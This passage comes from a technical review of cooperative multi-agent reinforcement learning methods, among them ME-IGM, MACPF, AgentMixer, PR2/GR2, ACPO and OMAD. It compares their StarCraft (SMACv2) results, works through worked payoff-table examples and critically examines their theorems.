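| Zerg, 5 vs 5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 37.2 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 35.2 | 29.1 |
| Protoss, 10 vs 11 | 50.4 | 44.9 | 42.5 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Terran, 10 vs 11 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 39.4 | 41.4 | 28.6 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
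| Zerg, 10 vs 11 | 32.6 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 1.5 | 14.0 |

The better of the two ME-IGM variants beat every baseline that learned without expert demonstrations on 14 of the 15 scenarios. The exception was Zerg with ten units per side, where independent PPO won 49.4% of battles and ME-QMIX won 49.1%. FOP's win rate dropped sharply as teams grew, and it never exceeded 2% with 20 units.

The lead over QMIX is less secure. Chen and colleagues copied the scores for QMIX, QPLEX and MAPPO from another paper. For their ablations, which remove one component at a time, they ran QMIX themselves, and on Terran it won 68% of its battles instead of 58.4%. That cuts ME-QMIX's advantage there from about 12 points to 2. Their ablations, with four runs per method, gave these win rates in the scenarios with five units a side:

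| Scenario | QMIX | QMIX with entropy | Transformation that can reorder actions | ME-QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 68 | 73 | 58 | 74 |
| Terran | 68 | 67 | 61 | 70 |
| Zerg | 41 | 40 | 41 | 48 |

The second method draws actions from a Boltzmann distribution over the raw qᵢ. It scored five points higher than QMIX on Protoss and one point lower on each of the other two races. The standard deviations are three to five points, so entropy alone barely changed QMIX's results. The order-preserving transformation added seven or eight points on Zerg and one and three points on the others, and only the Zerg gain is clearly larger than the noise.

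Replacing ME-QMIX's order-preserving component with an ordinary three-layer network, which can reorder the actions, lowered its performance by 7 to 16 points. This is the best evidence that preserving the order matters. On Protoss, Chen and colleagues also gave QMIX a longer period of random exploration, which did not improve its performance. This suggests that an entropy bonus leads to more useful exploration than uniformly random actions, at least on that scenario.

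In two Overcooked kitchens, both ME-IGM variants learned faster than the methods they extend and scored higher early in training.

### Why HASAC's ranking changes

HASAC won 90% or more of its battles on seven of the eight maps that Liu and colleagues tested in the original StarCraft benchmark. On SMACv2, it came last in all three scenarios with five units a side. Part of the difference arises because each agent controls the same unit in every battle on the original maps and can specialise, whereas SMACv2 changes the units, so every agent has to learn every role.

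HASAC's agents have separate networks, so each network learns only from its own agent's experience, while ME-QMIX's agents share one network and pool their data. Having less data per network may explain why HASAC's scores fell from 22.9% with five Protoss units to 12.1% with ten, although larger battles are also harder in general.

The settings weren't equally suitable for the two methods either. Chen and colleagues ran HASAC with the settings Liu and colleagues had chosen for the original benchmark, but set ME-QMIX's entropy target separately for each army, with a higher value for Terran. They list two hidden layers and no recurrent memory for HASAC, while ME-QMIX's agents have a recurrent network, which helps when units see only part of the battlefield. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs lasted up to 40 million steps, four times as long as those of Chen and colleagues.

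FOP's results follow the same pattern. It outperformed the other methods in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but lost in those of every later group that compared it with a method of their own. Each group knew its own algorithm best, and none tuned all the methods equally.

HASAC's largest gains came on simulated robot hands, which need continuous actions. ME-IGM works only with discrete actions, because each agent has to compare all its actions to find the one with the highest value.

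## Letting agents' choices depend on one another

FOP requires agents to choose independently even during training, although the soft optimal joint policy π\* is rarely a product of separate policies. Agents that choose one at a time, each seeing the choices before its own, can play any joint policy, including π\*. In most applications, however, agents have to act at the same time, without communicating. Most methods therefore let agents' choices depend on one another only during training.

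### One agent at a time

The chain rule of probability splits every joint policy into a sequence of single choices:

π(a | s) = π(a¹ | s) × π(a² | s, a¹) × … × π(aⁿ | s, a¹, …, aⁿ⁻¹).

For π\*, every factor is a Boltzmann distribution. Let G(a¹, …, aⁱ) be the soft maximum of Q over the actions of the agents that have yet to choose:

G(a¹, …, aⁱ) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a)/α ), summed over aⁱ⁺¹, …, aⁿ.

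Before anyone has chosen, G equals V, and once everyone has chosen, it equals Q. Agent i's factor is

π\*(aⁱ | s, a¹, …, aⁱ⁻¹) = exp( (G(a¹, …, aⁱ) − G(a¹, …, aⁱ⁻¹))/α ).

Multiplying the factors cancels every intermediate G and leaves exp((Q − V)/α), which is π\*.

In the payoff table at α = 5, G is 5.07 for A, 10.02 for B and 20.00 for C. Agent 1 therefore plays C 84% of the time, and agent 2 repeats agent 1's choice at least 98.7% of the time. C is worth 20 to agent 1 because agent 2 sees the choice and follows it, whereas C would be worth −12 against an independent partner that plays (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

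Each agent samples from only m actions, so no agent has to sum mⁿ terms to act. But the last agent still needs a value for each of its actions after every combination of the earlier agents' actions, which is mⁿ values in total. Practical methods approximate these values with neural networks.

### Passing choices along at run time

If the agents can communicate as they act, they can use these conditional policies directly. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) works out how few actions each agent has to see. It assumes that Q is a sum of terms, each involving at most two agents, and calls two agents neighbours if they share a term. Agent i must then see the action of every earlier agent that is a neighbour of agent i or of any agent that acts after i. If every agent sees these actions and responds as well as it can to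 every combination of them, the joint policy has the highest possible return.

The number of messages depends on the order in which agents choose. When the neighbours form a line, each agent has to see only the choice of the one before it. When they form a star and the central agent chooses first, the others need only the central agent's choice. If the central agent chooses last, everyone has to see all the earlier choices. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so Ding and colleagues use a greedy rule.

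Their theorem concerns ordinary return, but the same messages are enough for π\*. Terms of Q that involve only agents before agent i add the same amount to G(a¹, …, aⁱ) and G(a¹, …, aⁱ⁻¹), so they cancel in agent i's factor. The remaining terms involve an earlier agent only if it is a neighbour of agent i or of a later agent.

Their example has three agents in a line, each choosing 0 or 1. The team gets 2 if all play 0 and 1.2 if all play 1, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and agent 3 sees agent 2's, agents 2 and 3 can copy what they see. Agent 1 then gains by switching from 1 to 0, and the team leaves the worse equilibrium. If agents 1 and 3 choose first and agent 2 sees both, the team can stay at the worse equilibrium, because agents 1 and 3 would have to switch together.

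In larger one-step games of this kind, agents reached the best outcome with either the reduced or the full set of messages, while independent policies often converged to worse equilibria. On a 3×3 grid of traffic lights, where each light saw only its own intersection, the messages helped only slightly. On the StarCraft map MMM2, Ding and colleagues had to define which agents were neighbours, since the game has no obvious ones. QMIX with the reduced messages beat plain QMIX there, but QMIX with the full messages did worse, possibly because training with the full set needs more data.

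### Dependence only in training: MACPF

Multi-agent conditional policy factorisation (MACPF), by Wang and colleagues, uses conditional policies to train agents that later act alone. On the four-goal task where FOP failed, agents whose choices depended on one another during training found all four goals, as a central controller does.

The agents can solve that task without correlated choices. If each agent picks one of four directions at random, they agree a quarter of the time, and when they disagree the point stays where it is. After about four tries the point moves, and both agents can see which goal is now nearest. FOP therefore seems to fail partly because of how it learns, and not only because of the limit on what independent agents can express.

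MACPF works as follows, with hⁱ for agent i's own history of observations and actions.

1. Each agent has an independent policy πⁱ(aⁱ | hⁱ) and a correction bⁱ(aⁱ | hⁱ, a¹, …, aⁱ⁻¹), which a separate network computes. Their sum is the agent's dependent policy.
2. The agents collect experience with their dependent policies, choosing in a fixed order.
3. Each agent's value function has the same two parts. A mixing function adds up the agents' values, with weights that depend only on the state, and produces one joint value for the dependent team and another for the independent team. Both train on the same batches, and each counts the entropy of its own team.
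4. Each dependent policy minimises E[ αᵢ log πⁱ_dep − qᵢ_dep ], and this loss changes only the correction. Each independent policy minimises E[ αᵢ log πⁱ − qᵢ ], which changes only the independent part.
5. After training, the agents discard the corrections. They share nothing at run time.

Each of the two policy losses is a KL divergence from a Boltzmann distribution, as in FOP. The dependent team affects the independent one only through the experience it collects and the mixing function they share.

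In a matrix game with two optimal joint actions, MACPF's independent agents found an optimum in all five runs. QPLEX did so in 60% of runs and FOP in 40%, while QMIX and MAPPO never did. For StarCraft, the table gives the average percentage of battles won after two million steps. "Short sight" marks maps where Wang and colleagues cut the units' sight range from 9 to 6 and hid their allies.

| Map | MACPF | QMIX | QPLEX | FOP | MAPPO |
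|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 97.6 | 95.5 | 96.9 | 26.0 | 71.5 |
| MMM2 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 67.9 |
| corridor | 69.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 72.6 | 53.2 | 29.4 | 45.0 | 78.0 |
| 8m_vs_9m, short sight | 85.5 | 67.5 | 71.6 | 33.8 | 81.0 |
| 10m_vs_11m, short sight | 88.8 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 38.4 | 51.4 |

MACPF clearly beat FOP on all of these, but its lead over MAPPO is less certain. The corridor results varied by 35 points between runs, and two million steps is a short run for MAPPO, which won 97.5% there in Liu and colleagues' longer tests. A version without the dependent policies did worse on all four maps where Wang and colleagues tried it, which is better evidence that the dependence helps. On the four maps where they compared the two teams, the independent team performed about as well as the dependent one throughout training.

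### Does an equally good independent team exist?

Wang and colleagues justify discarding the corrections with a theorem. They state that for any dependent joint policy, some independent one has the same value in every state. The proof considers two independent policies, one that always plays the joint action with the highest Q-value and one that always plays the joint action with the lowest. Gradually changing one into the other moves the average Q-value through every value in between, so some independent policy along the way has the same average Q-value as the dependent policy. Using such a policy in every state gives the same return.

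When every agent sees the full state, there is always a product policy that achieves the highest return. In a product policy, each agent chooses its action independently of the others, given the state.

The theorem doesn't cover entropy, because the value in its proof is an average of Q with no entropy term, although MACPF trains on the soft objective. In the payoff table at α = 5, π\* earns 18.2 on average. An independent team matches that if agent 1 always plays C and agent 2 plays C 95.4% of the time and B otherwise, but its entropy bonus is only 0.9, compared with 2.7 for π\*. With the bonus included, π\* totals 20.9, and every independent team's total is at least 0.85 lower. The gap matters less when α is small, and on the hardest StarCraft maps Wang and colleagues fixed α at 0.001.

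More seriously, the proof treats the agents' histories as a state that all of them see. Suppose agent 1 sees a coin toss, agent 2 doesn't, and the team earns 1 if both call the coin correctly and 0 otherwise. If agent 2's choice can depend on agent 1's, the team can always earn 1, because agent 1 calls the coin and agent 2 copies the call. If the agents choose independently, agent 2 can only guess, so the team earns at most ½ on average. The theorem is therefore false for this game, and partial observation is the setting where agents need separate policies.

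### Can training find it?

Even when a good independent team exists, training still has to reach it. Liu and colleagues object that MACPF trains its independent policies to imitate the optimal joint policy, but that these policies "still lack the guarantee of converging to the optimum". Imitation is a slightly loose description, because the independent policies train on their own values and not on the dependent team's probabilities, but the objection still holds.

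MACPF's independent critic is a sum of one term per agent, so it can't represent the whole payoff table. But if the stored experience is almost all matches, the critic can fit them by giving each agent half the payoff, or 2.5 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C. With α at 0.5, its value at the end of the matrix-game runs, each agent then plays C more than 99.9% of the time.

Suppose (B, B) also gives a reward of 20. The critic fits the rewards for matching actions equally well if agent 1 values B at 12 and C at 8 while agent 2 values B at 8 and C at 12. Agent 1 then plays B, agent 2 plays C, and the team loses 20. Training on recorded mismatches would push the critic back towards an even split, but that leaves each agent indifferent between B and C. The five successes in the matrix game suggest that training usually breaks such ties, though neither the losses nor the theorem explains how.

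Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AgentMixer*, give a condition under which imitation does work. They consider a team that learns a joint policy with access to the full state and then trains each agent to copy it by minimising

E[ KL(joint policy ‖ product policy) ].

This recovers an optimal independent team if the best product policy has zero divergence from the optimal joint policy, meaning separate agents could play the joint policy from what each of them sees. Otherwise, each agent learns its marginal action probabilities, averaged over the states it can't tell apart, and the agents' actions often mismatch.

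In their example, two agents must cross by one of two passages, each wide enough for two small agents or one large one. The agents' sizes change from episode to episode, and each agent sees only its own. A planner that sees both sizes sends two small agents through the shorter passage together. Agents that copy the planner then crowd into the same passage even when one is large. The safe independent policy always sends the two agents through different passages.

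### Correlated exploration with matching modes

AgentMixer therefore trains the joint policy and the separate policies together. Each agent's policy uses only its own history. A central network takes all these policies and the full state and produces a correlated joint policy that the team uses to explore. To tie the joint policy to the separate ones, AgentMixer requires the most likely joint action to consist of the agents' own most likely actions. For continuous actions, the joint policy keeps each agent's mean and the central network sets only the spread. For discrete actions, the network generates the noise that perturbs each agent's choice.

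At run time each agent uses only its own history and shares nothing. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting team approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by systematically replacing one of its actions with another. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a team that always plays (A, A) would satisfy the guarantee.

On SMACv2, AgentMixer had the highest median win rate in every scenario with five units a side. It won 68% as Protoss, 71% as Terran and 66% as Zerg, while the best competing methods won 55%, 63% and 51%. With ten units a side, the advantage mostly disappeared. AgentMixer led 50% to 46% as Terran, tied at 52% as Zerg, and trailed 47% to 52% as Protoss. Li and colleagues also tested plain imitation on simulated Ant robots in which each agent saw only its own part of the body. The policy with full information did very well during training,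 but the agents that copied it performed poorly on their own.

### Modelling the partners' replies

An agent can also imagine the dependence. In probabilistic recursive reasoning, or PR2, Wen and colleagues write the joint policy from agent i's point of view as

π(aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ | s) = πⁱ(aⁱ | s) × π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ | s, aⁱ),

which is agent i's own choice followed by its partners' reply. The agent learns a model ρ of that reply and judges each of its own actions by

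Σ ρ(a⁻ⁱ | s, aⁱ) Q(s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ), summed over a⁻ⁱ.

An ordinary policy gradient would average over the partners' actions without accounting for how they depend on aⁱ. A correction factor, the ratio of the partners' true reply probability to the modelled one, makes the gradient exact if the agent knows the true probabilities.

Wen and colleagues' later method, generalised recursive reasoning (GR2), derives the best-fitting model of how partners reply to a given aⁱ, in which the probability of a reply a⁻ⁱ is proportional to exp(Q(s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ)). This assumes that partners will act in the agent's interest, which is reasonable when they share a reward. With Q divided by α = 5 in the payoff table, A, B and C are worth 4.7, 9.9 and 20.0 under the model, but −5, −14 and −12 against the actual partner, which plays (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If both agents use the model, both move to C, and relative overgeneralization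 disappears.

Modeling the partner as replying is risky because it actually acts at the same time. If agent 1 switches to C while its partner still plays A, the team loses 20 until the partner changes. If (B, B) also has a payoff of 20, B and C have equal value under the model, which doesn't help the agents agree on one. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a discrete version in which each agent computes the others' replies from its own critic, and cautions that these may not match what the others do. The critic also needs an output for every joint action, so it becomes impractical for large teams.

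GR2 extends the reasoning to more levels. In its standard example, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to half the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, which averages 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks 25, a level-2 player picks about 13, and so on towards the only equilibrium, 0. GR2 agents respond either to partners one level below or to a mixture of all lower levels.

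More levels of reasoning don't help a team choose between equilibria. Wen and colleagues prove that once an agent at some level plays its part of a Nash equilibrium with certainty, agents at all higher levels follow it. Agents whose level-1 reasoning leads to (A, A) would therefore stay there at every higher level. PR2's convergence proof covers agents that all use the method in games with only one Nash equilibrium, but the game in the payoff table has seven.

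Tian and colleagues' method, ROMMEO, reverses the order. Each agent first predicts its partners' actions and then chooses its own given that prediction, while a KL penalty keeps the predictions close to what the partners have been doing. None of these methods requires agents to exchange anything at run time, but the agents do need to see one another's past actions during training.

### Depending on a partner's policy instead of its action

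Agents can predict one another's policies exactly if they see the same state and hold copies of the same networks. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses this by having agents choose in order. Each agent takes as input the action probabilities of the agents before it, but never their sampled actions. The actions stay independent, so the team plays a product policy, but a later agent's policy adapts when an earlier agent's policy changes.

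Training spreads one step of the game over n small steps. Each agent's value function learns from the value function of the next agent in the chain, and only the last agent's value function learns from the reward. Each small step discounts by the nth root of γ, so a whole step of the game still discounts by γ.

Matsunaga and colleagues work through the payoff table, considering only deterministic policies. Suppose both agents always play A. In the first round, agent 1 keeps A because agent 2 plays A whatever agent 1 does. Meanwhile, agent 2 learns to reply to each policy agent 1 might adopt by playing the same action. In the second round, agent 1 compares payoffs of 5, 10 and 20 and switches to C, and agent 2 does the same. This procedure also settles ties. If (B, B) also had a payoff of 20, agent 1 would pick either B or C, and agent 2 would match its choice.

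They prove that, with exact tables, this method reaches the best joint policy and not merely a Nash equilibrium. The theorem concerns ordinary return. If α times each agent's entropy were added to the reward, an exact version would find the product policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from π\*. Agent 1 would evaluate each of its possible policies together with agent 2's best reply, and would find that the pair near (C, C) is worth 20.0 and the pair near (A, A) only 5.1. Liu and colleagues wrongly claimed this result for a single sweep of best replies. However, agent 2 has to learn a reply to every probability distribution agent 1 could adopt.

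In their comparison, they also state that Liu and colleagues' exact procedure found (C, C) at α = 5 from the usual starting point, but only the trained version did.

The practical algorithm replaces the tables with PPO and loses the guarantee. In a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves, it beat MAPPO and HAPPO on every task, by the widest margins with 8 and 12 robots. On SMACv2 it was roughly level with QMIX, averaging returns of 17.0 to QMIX's 16.5 with five Protoss units and 12.8 to QMIX's 14.3 with five Zerg units. A version that kept the extra inputs but removed the chained values performed about as well as MAPPO, so the gain comes from the chaining.

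At run time the agents exchange no messages, but each one needs the policies of all the agents before it, so the last of ten agents runs nine other networks before its own. When agents see different things, they can't compute one another's action probabilities. Each agent instead trains a network to estimate them from its own history, and the exact result no longer applies.

Matsunaga and colleagues also criticise methods like MACPF for needing a centrally coordinated team to collect the training data. This is easy in a simulator, but they argue that it is impractical for many real systems, where communication takes too many resources.

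### Diffusion policies for each agent

Some recent work makes each agent's own policy more flexible instead. A diffusion policy can have several peaks, unlike a Gaussian policy. *Diffusing to Coordinate*, by Li and colleagues (a different group from AgentMixer's), presents OMAD, which gives each agent a diffusion policy and replaces the policy's entropy with a lower bound. Let a_H be the noise the policy starts from and a₀ the action it reaches after H steps. The probability of a path from a_H to a₀ is easy to compute, but the probability of a₀ itself would require an integral over all the paths that lead to it.

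They use the reverse process, which adds noise to a finished action step by step with known probabilities q. For each agent,

H(πⁱ) ≥ E[ log q(a₁, …, a_H | a₀, s) − log πⁱ(a₀, …, a_H | s) ],

where the average is over paths that the policy generates. The gap between the two sides is a KL divergence, and it vanishes when removing the noise exactly reverses adding it. Since the agents act independently, the sum of these bounds is a lower bound on the joint entropy.

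OMAD uses this sum in place of the entropy in the critic's target and in tuning α. All agents update their policies at the same time on a shared loss, the KL divergence between whole paths. This loss is never smaller than the KL divergence between the distribution of the policies' actions and exp(Q/α)/Z. The critic learns the full distribution of returns, not only the average.

At run time each agent runs its own denoising steps without sharing anything, so the joint policy is still a product of the agents' individual policies. Giving each agent's policy more peaks doesn't let the agents coordinate on one of them. In the payoff table, softmax policies can already represent every distribution over three actions, so a diffusion policy would add nothing. Diffusion policies can help when an agent has several good actions that don't depend on its partners' choices, or when wider exploration finds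 better behaviour.

The experiments fit the second explanation. With two agents controlling an Ant robot, OMAD visited 68.3% of a grid of positions in 250,000 steps, compared with 55.0% for HASAC and 48.4% for HATD3. Across ten continuous-control tasks, it needed between a fifth and two-fifths as many steps as the strongest baselines to reach the same performance. Part of that gain may come from the critic, which also differs from HASAC's.

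OMAD remained sensitive to the entropy weight. On the same Ant task, it did not converge with α fixed at 0.1, but it achieved high returns with 0.01, 0.001 and automatic tuning, the best near 6,000. It also needed eight denoising steps to reach that level, and with two or four its return stayed below 4,500.
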